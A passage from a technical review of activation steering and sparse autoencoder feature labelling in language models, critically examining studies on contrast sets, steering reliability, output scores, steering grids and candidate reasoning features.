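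If the table does cover both kinds of problem, a constant push towards one label could still explain the results. Suppose the model's preference for "entailment" over "contradiction" is 5 on entailments and 2 on contradictions, so it answers "entailment" to both. Subtracting 3 leaves 2 and −1, and both answers are right. Subtracting 6 leaves −1 and −4, and the model answers "contradiction" to both. When 3 is subtracted, the push only corrects the model's threshold, because the model could already tell the two kinds apart. Repeating Cross-Rule Transfer at the lower strengths would show whether this happened. Measuring the angle between the vector and the output weights for the two labels would also help. Yuan and Vlachos recommend that check but left it for later work.

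### Looping on "Imagine"

A vector can pick up a single word from the prompts even when there are no answer labels. Xu used questions from a collection of online explanations to make 600 training pairs, with prompts such as "Explain [concept] using an analogy" and "Explain [concept] technically". The vector is the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token of the prompt. When Xu added it to technical prompts, the models began to explain things by analogy. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the quality of the analogies, scored by another language model, rose from 2.74 to 3.53 on a five-point scale. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. In a small check on three models, 15 people rated steered answers above unsteered ones but below answers to an explicit request for an analogy.

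At strength 2.0, the vector made Gemma repeat the word "imagine" over and over. Every token has an output direction, and the better the final activation lines up with it, the more likely the token becomes. Xu found that the part of the vector along the output direction of "Imagine" was 10.27% as long as the whole vector in Gemma and 7.68% in Llama. The shares for "think", "analogy", "like", "similar" and "metaphor" were smaller. Xu then subtracted the part along each of these directions:

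v_clean = v − Σ (v · dₜ) dₜ

Here dₜ is the output direction of token t, rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over the listed tokens. At strength 2.0, the cleaned vector reduced uses of "imagine" from 37–40 to 3–6 in Gemma and from 4 to 1 in Llama. The endless loop was gone, although at strengths of 3 and above the model could still get stuck on "Okay" or "picture". At ordinary strengths, the two vectors performed about equally well.

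The cleaned vector was only 1–5% shorter than the original. That doesn't show that the direction is mostly semantic, although Xu takes it as confirmation. One reason is that a projection can remove a sizable part of a vector while shortening it only slightly. The removed part and the remainder are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the original. If the vector shrinks by 5%, the removed part is √(1 − 0.95²) = 31% as long as the original, and if it shrinks by 1%, the removed part is 14% as long. These figures are approximate because output directions overlap and the projection formula subtracts any overlap more than once.

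The length of a part of the vector is also a poor guide to its effect. Removing this small part eliminated up to 92% of the repetitions, so another part just as small could be responsible for most of the steering. The list also omits some words that matter, such as "Okay" and "picture". And the vector enters Gemma-2-9B-IT at layer 18 of 42, so the remaining layers can turn it into particular words even if it has no overlap with those words' output directions.

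The remainder may also reflect the wording of the prompts. All the training pairs came from a few templates, and Xu read the activations just after the request, before the model had explained anything. A direction that represents a request for an analogy would therefore fit the data as well as one that represents analogy itself.

Xu's sample answers from the Gemma and Llama models, all steered with the cleaned vector, begin with "Imagine" or "Think of". Such an opening may lead a model into an analogy, much as "wait" may lead it into further reflection. But the answers contain more than a stock phrase. One compares cancelling a credit card to shrinking a pie, so that the same debt takes up a larger share. The experiment is good evidence that the vector causes analogies, but it doesn't show what the vector represents. It would help to forbid the usual opening phrases and see whether the analogies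 still appear, or to build a second vector from differently worded requests and compare the two.

Xu also argues that the analogy direction exists in every base model, meaning a model before instruction training. But a difference in means exists for any two sets of texts, so its existence alone is weak evidence, and steering with it never produced good explanations in the Gemma base models. The evidence is stronger for Qwen, whose base and instruction-trained vectors had cosines of 0.94–0.97 at the best-matching pair of layers, compared with at most 0.30 for Llama.

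### Inputs that move the wrong way

A vector that works on average can still fail on many individual inputs. Braun describes how Panickssery and colleagues reported meaningful average effects on seven behaviours in Meta's Llama 2 chat models, along with some weak ones. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that the same kind of vector had the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. They attributed this partly to the models' bias towards certain answer tokens, such as A over B, which persisted even when the training data were balanced. Behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama 2 also tended to be hard to steer in a Qwen model, which suggested that the difficulty came more from the dataset than from the model.

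Braun's thesis, written in 2025 and posted in February 2026, looks for warning signs in the activations used to build the vector. It covers 36 multiple-choice datasets and one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions per dataset. Steering succeeds on a question if it raises the score of the answer that matches the behaviour relative to the other answer. Steering lowered this relative score on 29–43% of the test questions, depending on the type of training prompt. For individual datasets, the figure ranged from 3% to 50%.

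One predictor of success is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference from each training pair. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The steering vector is their mean, (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.95 with it. The differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) give the same steering vector, but each has a cosine of only 0.6 with it, so the vector describes them much less well.

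The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two sets of training activations. Braun measures each activation's position along the vector and calculates

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the mean positions of the two sets, and s⁺² and s⁻² are their variances. A large d′ means that the sets are far apart compared with their spread. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ both went with larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

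All seven types of training prompt gave similar average results, and datasets that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard with the others. Braun concludes that unreliable steering comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, which a single direction may not capture, and that better training texts are unlikely to fix it. Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational. The seven types also use the same underlying questions, so a flaw in those questions could make a behaviour look hard to steer with all of them.

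Close agreement among the differences between pairs does not show that a vector has captured the intended behaviour. The differences agreed more closely when Braun's prompts included instructions or examples. With instructions and no answer letter filled in, the vector from just ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full set for most datasets. But these vectors steered no better. Putting similar instructions in every pair would make the differences alike whether or not they captured the behaviour. A vector that contained only an answer label could also score very well on both of Braun's measures.

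*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) examines the same question with a wider range of measures, including signal-to-noise ratios and the shape of the activation clouds. The hypothesis is again that steering is more reliable when the two sets are well separated. Researchers may be able to use these measures to predict that a vector is likely to fail, but they cannot use them to identify what separates the sets.

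### A checklist for contrast sets

1. Cross the concept with wording and answer label. With two wordings and two labels there are eight combinations, counting texts with and without the concept, and each should have the same number of texts.
2. Put the obvious cue words on both sides, as with "sorry" in the apology example.
3. Let each answer label stand for the concept equally often, and change the order of the options separately from the labels.
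4. If the sets consist of a model's successes and failures, balance the answers it gave as well as the correct answers. If every success has the same answer, collect other examples.
5. Write requests and instructions in many ways, so that no template appears in every pair.
6. Build separate vectors from different wordings, label schemes and formats, and check that each one steers on the others' texts.
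7. Keep one wording and one label scheme out of the training texts altogether, and test the finished vector on them at every strength that will be used.

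## Choosing a sparse autoencoder feature and checking its label

SAE features have no names after training, so they need labels that describe what they respond to before anyone can choose one for a concept such as apology or legal style. Language models now do most of this labelling.

### How a feature gets its label

Automatic labelling usually takes four steps:

1. Run the model and its SAE over a large collection of texts, and keep the passages on which the feature has its highest values.
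2. Show these passages to another language model and ask for a short description of what they share.
3. Give a language model this description and some new passages, and ask it to predict which of them activate the feature.
4. Compare the predictions with the feature's real values.

OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2023 to explain single neurons, and others extended it to SAE features. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the version in SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. That version's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions in the fourth step. Some researchers instead start from categories that people have already assigned, such as the topic tags on Stack Exchange.

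A wrong label can score well. Suppose a researcher runs the procedure on feature A from the earlier example, which responds to the word "sorry". Its top texts are nearly all apologies, so the language model labels it "apology". The new passages are 45 apologies with "sorry", 3 apologies without it, 2 uses of "sorry" that don't apologise for anything, and 50 passages with neither. The label gives the wrong prediction for only five of the 100 passages, so it scores 0.95. The label "the word 'sorry'" would score 1, but a researcher satisfied with 0.95 has no reason to try it. Adding more hard negatives to the new passages or inserting "sorry" into unrelated texts would expose the mistake.

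Top texts also leave out a feature's lower values, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature's response to other landmarks.

### Input features and output features

All four steps concern the model's input texts. None involves changing the feature's value and reading what the model then writes, so even a perfect label describes what activates the feature but not its effect on the model's output.

Arad and colleagues describe a feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on "primary" and whose decoder direction points towards the output directions of "primary" and its variants. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if it were continuing from "primary". The label correctly describes the input that activates the feature, and the model may even use the feature to track that the word has just appeared. But steering with it would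 not help someone who wanted the model to write about primary things.

To measure the difference, Arad and colleagues first use the logit lens, which lists the tokens that a direction promotes. They apply the model's final normalisation to the feature's decoder direction, multiply the result by the output weights, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest values. They then compute two scores from this list.

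To compute the input score, the researchers take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and find the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list. It is 0.82 for the "primary" feature.

The output score measures what happens when they strengthen the feature. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's value by ten times the highest value that any feature has there. From the list they take the token that is now the most probable and calculate

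P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where p is the token's probability, r is its rank among all possible next tokens, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with steering minus P without it. The rank hardly matters for most tokens, since a token in 1,000th place out of 250,000 still has a factor of 0.996. In effect, the output score is the rise in probability of one listed token. The "primary" feature scores 0.000005, while a feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" scores 0.81. When the researchers steered with the "hair" feature at a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

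They computed both scores for 6,800 features, 100 chosen at random from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Only a few features scored high on both, and these often promoted a word that commonly appears with the one they detected. For example, one feature with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses".

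A feature with a low input score can still be easy to label. A feature that fires on "her long blonde" and promotes "hair" would have an input score of 0, although both its input and its effect are easy to describe. The rarity of features with two high scores therefore shows only that few features promote the same words that activate them, and features with clear labels may still be able to steer.

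### What filtering by output score gains

Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by counting how often tokens from a feature's list appeared in steered texts. Across all features, these tokens appeared an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 times per text. Among features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Removing features at random instead did not raise the average significantly. The test is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens determine both the output score and the measure of success.

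Their test on the AxBench benchmark avoids this problem. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any one makes the final score zero. The test covers 1,000 pairs of a concept and an SAE feature in the instruction-trained Gemma-2-9B.

| Features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
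|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in the rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares the filtered features with the published scores. The filtered score is 1.9 times the score from the researchers' own rerun at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. The researchers suggest that their rerun may have scored higher than the published results because of a different sample of instructions or instability in the language model's ratings. The filtered averages cover only concepts whose feature passed the threshold, so a user who wants one of the other concepts needs a different feature or a different method.

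Another common way to choose features is to compare their values on contrasting texts, but this also misses good ones. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) kept the 50 top-ranked features and added 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these mixed sets steered better than the top 100. The researchers suggest that an SAE often splits a concept into several similar features, some of which rank low despite steering well.

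### Labels for effects and labels for functions

If the texts that most activate a feature don't reveal its effect, the label can draw on the output instead. Arad and colleagues report that Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed such descriptions in 2025 and argued that a feature is best explained by its activating texts together with the tokens it promotes. The label for the feature in layer 22 would then include "hair", whatever words activate the feature.

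A list of promoted tokens describes a feature well only if the feature has much the same effect in every text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 features each. They set an active feature to zero and recorded the change in every token's logit, the score from which the model computes the token's probability. They repeated this in many contexts and checked whether the changes pointed in the same direction across contexts.

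They distinguish two roles for a feature, named after programming terms. A value-like feature carries fixed information, such as the country a city belongs to. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains. In one of their copying tasks, a sequence repeats within a prompt of random words, and the model has to give the word that followed the sequence the first time. That word is "enlarged" in one prompt and an unrelated word in another.

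To find pointer-like features, the researchers looked for those active just before the answer in at least 90% of a task's prompts. Between 4 and 78 features qualified, depending on the task and the SAE. In a task where the model had to learn arbitrary labels for groups of words, setting nine of these features to zero cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Doing the same to nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

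Few features of either kind had a consistent effect along one direction. Value-like features often had effects confined to a few directions, while the effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered. The selection method makes some scatter likely, because a feature that is active regardless of the answer can hardly promote the same answer every time. Still, the removal results show that a feature can be important to a task even when no list of tokens describes its effect. A label like "copies the word that followed last time" might be accurate for such a feature, but its input and output scores would probably be low. This may partly explain why Arad and colleagues found that both scores were low in the middle layers.

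### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with well-labelled features are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, combining three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they computed an average interpretability score and an average steering score. The steering score came from 100 of the SAE's features, rated as in AxBench.

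They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. For every pair of SAEs, one checks whether the SAE with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score. Without ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

so 1 means identical rankings, 0 no relation and −1 opposite rankings. Across the 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In other words, the SAE with better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with τ at 0.54 for those with about 50 active features per token. It was close to zero or negative for those with 520 or more, although each of these groups contains only 15 SAEs.

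The comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a feature with a good label steers better than one with a poor label in the same SAE. The method itself should also produce some positive relation between interpretability and steering scores, because the concepts for steering come from automatic labels of the SAE's own features. If a label is wrong, the judge checks the steered text for the wrong concept, and both scores fall.

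Wang and colleagues then chose features by the change in token confidence, a new measure of how much strengthening a feature changes the average negative log-probability of the k most likely next tokens. Features that change this average a lot in either direction are candidates for steering.

| Features | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
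| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The researchers report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table differ by only 41%, 37% and 13%. They also divided the candidates into several subsets, measured how well each subset steered, and kept the best one for each SAE, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

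Interpretability does not predict how much an SAE benefits from this selection. Its correlation with the percentage gain in steering score is τ = −0.069. The researchers write that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishes after selection, but to show that, they would have to correlate interpretability with the steering scores after selection, not with the gains. Suppose selection raises a well-labelled SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and a poorly labelled one from 0.10 to 0.25. The poorly labelled SAE gains more, 150% against 100%, yet the well-labelled one still steers better.

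### A disclaimer feature at five strengths

Researchers usually check a label by steering with the feature once, at a typical strength, and seeing whether the text fits the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this covers one cell of what they call a steering grid. The grid has a column for each strength and rows for single features, several features together, and random directions that disturb the activations equally.

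Their main example is a feature in layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because the texts that activated it most strongly tended to open with phrases about not having personal thoughts or emotions. They then asked the model eight questions about itself, such as whether it is sentient, 12 times at each steering strength. The feature's direction had length 1, while the activations on the calibration prompts had an average length of about 1,577.

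| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged as broken | Lexical diversity (unsteered = 1) | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

At +500, the model stopped disclaiming in most answers and adopted a contemplative voice. In reply to the question about sentience, it described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". If the feature simply produced disclaimers, strengthening it should not make them rarer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that "AI self-disclaimer" describes what the feature does at ordinary values, but not what the direction does when they push further along it.

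The last three columns weaken this example. The usual detector flags an answer as broken if it is very short or repeats a word or character many times in a row, and it flagged nothing at +500. But lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total, was less than half its normal level. Only 12 of the 96 answers were intact, meaning varied enough and with no repeated sequence of five words. Most of the others recycled phrases about pondering. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen's answers are already degenerate in much of the range where its voice changes.

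The label may also be wrong. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked two fresh instances of Claude Opus 4.7 to label the feature from its four top texts. Both described introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth, and neither mentioned disclaimers. Given that label, one would roughly expect a more contemplative voice at higher strength. The two labellers did not foresee that the voice would spread to recipes and car engines, which two other labellers noticed when they saw steered texts.

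A feature with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B-it provides a cleaner case. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, while the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. Diversity stayed at 0.98 of normal and 88.9% of the answers were intact, so broken text does not explain the new voice. Most answers contained both the "we" voice and a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the voice as replacing the disclaimer. The drop in disclaimers is consistent with the feature's label, but the label is incomplete because nothing in it suggests the "we" voice.

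It is not known how common such switches are. The researchers screened 50 Qwen features with a rule fixed beforehand. It flagged only one, and steering with that feature produced single words separated by commas. The rule also missed the original disclaimer feature. One of its conditions was that the unsteered model should not assign too low a probability to the steered text. This favours the wrong texts, because endless repetition is more predictable than a coherent change of voice.

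### Suppressing three features at once

In the joint rows of the grid, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen combined the disclaimer feature with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder and the cosmos. Suppressing any one of the three alone at −500 left Qwen's answers to everyday requests intact. Suppressing all three at −500 produced a tomato soup recipe that kept its layout but was full of invented codes and misspelled words, and an explanation of car engines that kept repeating "high-pressure".

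Part of the difference is the size of the push. The three directions have length 1 and pairwise cosines of −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so the length of their sum is

√(3 + 2 × (−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)) = 1.91

Suppressing all three features at −500 therefore moves the activation by about 955, almost twice as far as suppressing one. The fair comparison is with a single feature suppressed at −1000, and at that strength each of the three alone also breaks the engine explanation. As controls, the researchers also tested 50 random directions and five other sets of three features that are active on everyday requests. The push is about the same size in all the rows below.

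| Condition | Answers | With placeholder codes | Flagged as broken | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 90 | 1 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| All three features, −500 | 72 | 7 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 2,400 | 6 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other sets of three, −500 | 360 | 0 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

Random directions reduce diversity as much as the philosophy feature does, and the detector flags their answers more often, but they damage the answers in a different way. In a smaller run with five random directions, 31 of 40 answers to the recipe prompt still mentioned tomato or olive oil and had the structure of a recipe. Only the combination of the three original features regularly produced a template with codes in place of content. The evidence for this pattern is only seven answers, four of them recipes, and the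 confidence intervals for the combination and the single feature overlap slightly.

Changing several features together also broke more answers than random directions did in the other two models. In Gemma, strengthening three features together broke 58.3% of the answers to everyday requests, while random directions of the same size broke 1.7%. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the only one of the three models with an SAE trained on the instruction-trained model itself, suppressing features together broke 20.8%, and random directions broke none. However, a single Llama feature at matched size broke 12.5%. With 24 answers in each group, that difference is too small to show that combining features matters in Llama.

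Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen infer that the three Qwen features jointly help the model fill a text with sensible content, a role that none of their labels suggests. But their experiments suppress a feature by subtracting a fixed amount of its direction, whatever its current value. They chose features that are much more active on introspective answers than on recipes. On a recipe there is little to remove, so most of the subtraction pushes the activation past the point where the feature is off. The resulting damage is weak evidence that the model uses these features to write recipes. Setting the three features to zero, as Hoang and colleagues did with theirs, would be a more direct test.

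## Testing whether a feature follows meaning or wording

A label based on a feature's top texts can't show whether the feature follows a concept or the usual wording for it. Several groups had reported reasoning features after comparing step-by-step reasoning with other text. Ma and colleagues tested whether hundreds of SAE features that looked like reasoning features followed reasoning itself or the wording typical of it.

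### Selecting 100 candidates

Ma and colleagues took their reasoning text from two collections. One, s1K, has 1,000 hard mathematics problems with detailed reasoning. The other, General Inquiry, has 6,000 questions and answers from many fields. For comparison they used general web text. They cut everything into pieces of 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest value in each piece, and calculated Cohen's d:

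d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. A feature that averages 8 on reasoning text and 5 on other text, with a pooled standard deviation of 3, has a d of 1. The researchers kept the 100 features with the highest d as candidates.

They repeated this in 22 configurations. The 14 main ones combine two reasoning collections with seven choices of model and layer, across two Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model. Six more use older Llama and Gemma models, and the last two use a measure other than d to rank the features. In the main configurations, the candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, which is medium to large by the usual conventions.

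A feature for reasoning in general should rank high on both collections. In the Gemma 3 models, however, the two lists of 100 features for the same layer shared only 11 to 32. Most candidates therefore seem tied to the kind of text in one collection, which counted against them on the response test even before anyone changed the wording.

### Inserting a few tokens

The next step, token injection, is a version of the cue test. For each candidate feature, the researchers ranked tokens by the feature's average value on each one in reasoning text. They then inserted three of the top ten into ordinary text, either at the front, scattered throughout or in place of random words. Other variants inserted short sequences of tokens, or tokens together with the words that often precede them. If the feature tracks reasoning, its value should hardly change, because a few inserted words don't turn ordinary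 text into reasoning.

The researchers calculated d again, this time between the altered and unaltered texts, and classified each feature by the variant with the largest effect. The last column totals the results for the main configurations' 1,400 candidates, some of which appear on more than one list.

| Class | Effect of injection | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8 | 44% |
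| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

Across the main configurations, injection activated 45% to 90% of the candidates, counting the first three classes together. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43% to 96%.

These totals include some small effects. If the values were normally distributed, an altered text would score higher than an unaltered one 56% of the time at a d of 0.2 and 71% of the time at a d of 0.8, compared with 50% by chance. The token-driven class therefore provides fair evidence of features that follow wording, while the weakly token-driven class provides little. In the two Gemma 2 models, only 1% to 8% of candidates were in the token-driven class.

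In one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on s1K, inserting the chosen tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so the insertion reproduced the high values much better than the typical ones. Both increases are measured against unaltered text. Inserting three unrelated tokens as a control would show how much of the rise comes from the chosen tokens and how much from disrupting the text.

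### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Ma and colleagues gave the context-dependent features a harder test, taking at most 20 from each configuration. They showed Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, a feature's top tokens and some reasoning passages with the feature's value on every token. Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might detect, and then wrote two kinds of text:

1. Counterexamples, which contain the pattern but no reasoning. One counts if the feature exceeds half of its highest value on the reasoning samples.
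2. Paraphrases of the feature's top reasoning passages, which keep the meaning and change the wording. One counts if the feature stays below 5% of that highest value.

Gemini wrote five of each per round and could revise its guess for up to ten rounds. The search ended early once three of each had succeeded, and Gemini then judged the feature.

One feature in Gemma-3-4B fired on a passage about a girl who has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, in which the writer explains that the problem calls for subtraction. According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects first-person accounts with words such as "first", "effectively" and "thoroughly". The feature also fired on someone's account of stocking a break room and thoroughly organising the cables, but not on a solution to the sticker problem that Gemini wrote in impersonal sentences.

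Gemini classified none of the 248 features tested in the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them. Another 126 tests in the remaining configurations also found none. Among the 153 features with reported statistics, the search ended within two rounds for three quarters and used all ten rounds for three features.

The strict thresholds favour the researchers' conclusion, since a paraphrase counts only if it reduces a feature's activation almost to zero. It is harder to judge whether the paraphrases keep the reasoning. The impersonal sticker solution keeps it, but another passage, in which the writer works out which areas of AI research to mention, became a plain report that generative AI is advancing rapidly. That version keeps the conclusion and drops the deliberation, so a feature for deliberation should stop activating on it.

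It is also unclear how many features of any kind could withstand the search. A capable model, shown where the feature fires, makes up to 50 attempts of each kind, and three successes are enough to count against the feature. Running the same search on features for simpler concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, would show whether a score of zero is specific to reasoning.

Finally, the researchers steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three s1K features, adding twice each feature's highest value. They measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

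| Test | No steering | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues call these changes minimal in their abstract, but that is true only of the third feature. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is worse than guessing and suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. None of the scores improved, but the experiment tested only three features at one strength, so it can't show whether a feature plays no part in reasoning or was steered too strongly. Ma and colleagues treat the experiment as supplementary and don't consider steering a reliable sign that a feature encodes reasoning.

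### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such results from SAEs. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ represents a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is the cue's size. The vector g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is spread randomly over k − 1 other directions, which are at right angles to one another and to v₁, and its expected squared length is 1.

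They then assume an ideal SAE whose decoder W contains exactly these k directions. It chooses the feature values z that minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

Because the directions are at right angles, the SAE can solve for each one separately. If the activation has component x along a direction, the best value is x − λ/2 when x is above λ/2, x + λ/2 when x is below −λ/2, and 0 otherwise. So each component shrinks toward 0 by λ/2, or becomes 0 if its magnitude is less than that.

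Take λ = 0.4, a = 1 and b = 1. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8, which leaves 64% of its energy, meaning its squared length. The varied part starts with the same energy on average but divides it among k − 1 directions. With 100 directions, the typical size along each is 0.1, well below the cut-off of 0.2. The theorem states that the expected energy left in the varied part is at most

b² √(2/π) exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

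Here u is the cut-off divided by the typical size along one direction. The proof also contains an exact formula for the expected energy, which gives the last column.

| k | Typical size per direction | u | Energy left, upper bound | Energy left, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 401 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.00007 | 0.000006 |

The SAE keeps less of the reasoning as the number of ways to express it grows, while the cue stays at 0.64. The researchers prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest values.

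They describe the model as a motivation for their experiments, and it simplifies a lot. A real SAE has to learn its directions, which overlap, and its encoder computes the values in one step instead of solving a minimisation problem. More important, the model spreads every piece of reasoning thinly over all the directions, whereas SAEs are designed for activations made up of a few strong ones. If each text used only 4 of the 100 directions, at size 0.5 each, the total energy would still be 1, but each value would shrink to 0.3, leaving 0.36 of the energy.

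The varied part also averages to zero, so reasoning texts in this model share only the cue. A difference in means would also return only the cue. The algebra doesn't require v₁ to stand for a word, so if a language model had a stable direction for reasoning itself, the same calculation would show an SAE keeping it. The theorem explains how an SAE could miss a concept that takes many forms, but experiments are needed to determine whether language models represent reasoning that way.

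### Useful cues and mixed features

A verbal cue may help a model reason. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that inserting certain tokens early in an answer shifts a model's later activations towards those on reasoning traces and raises its accuracy. The researchers could also choose the cue. After they trained the model on data in which "chicken" replaced "okay", "Chicken" prompted it to reason, and the word kept its ordinary uses. A feature that detects "chicken" could then help to start the reasoning, yet it would fail the tests of Ma and colleagues. The tests would correctly show that the feature follows a word unrelated to reasoning, but they would give little evidence about whether the model uses the feature to reason. To find out, researchers would have to remove the feature while the model reasons.

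A feature can also respond to both the cue and the concept, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a feature might have a value of 8 on reasoning with "wait", 5 on reasoning without it, 5 on "wait" alone and 0 on neither. Injecting "wait" into ordinary text raises it from 0 to 5, so the injection test classes it as token-driven, but it would still activate on paraphrased reasoning that omits the word. Only context-dependent features went on to the paraphrase test in this study. For the 74% of candidates that responded to injection, the study therefore provides evidence that a cue is enough to activate them, but no evidence that they need one.

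Several features together may also follow reasoning, even if none does alone. The small overlap between the two lists of candidates fits this explanation as well as the explanation that the features are tied to wording. Solving an equation and planning an answer about AI may be different activities, though both are called reasoning. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations and leave open whether reasoning is spread over many features.

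### Features that stay active under paraphrase

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested features that they had not chosen for any particular concept. They measured each feature's sensitivity, which is how often a feature that is active on a text is still active on a paraphrase. They trained SAEs on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using the TopK design, which keeps only the k highest-scoring features for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

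When the SAE grew from 3,072 to 12,288 features and k rose with it, sensitivity fell for both common and rare features. It fell from 0.998 to 0.956 for common features, which are active at least half the time, and from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features, which are active between 0.5% and 5% of the time.

A feature that is active most of the time will often be active on an unrelated text too, so the rare features provide better evidence that features follow something deeper than wording, even though the common ones look far more reliable. The rare features were active on roughly 60% of the paraphrases, whereas one would expect about 5% at most if the paraphrases were unrelated texts. They could still be following a broad topic, or a word that survives the paraphrase.

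Some of the failures come from how a TopK SAE selects features, not from wording. It keeps only the k highest-scoring features, so a feature can drop out when another scores slightly higher, even if its own score has barely changed. Huang and colleagues found that features closest to the cut-off dropped out on 94.1% of paraphrases and those farthest from it on 0.6%. When they varied k and the number of features separately, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while the number of features had little effect. A training change that rewards features for keeping their rank under paraphrase raised this sensitivity by 8.8 percentage points on new texts.

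A feature that stops firing on one paraphrase may already have been close to the cut-off. That probably doesn't explain the results for the candidate reasoning features, because Ma and colleagues paraphrased the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and Huang and colleagues saw hardly any dropouts in such cases.

### One language in two scripts

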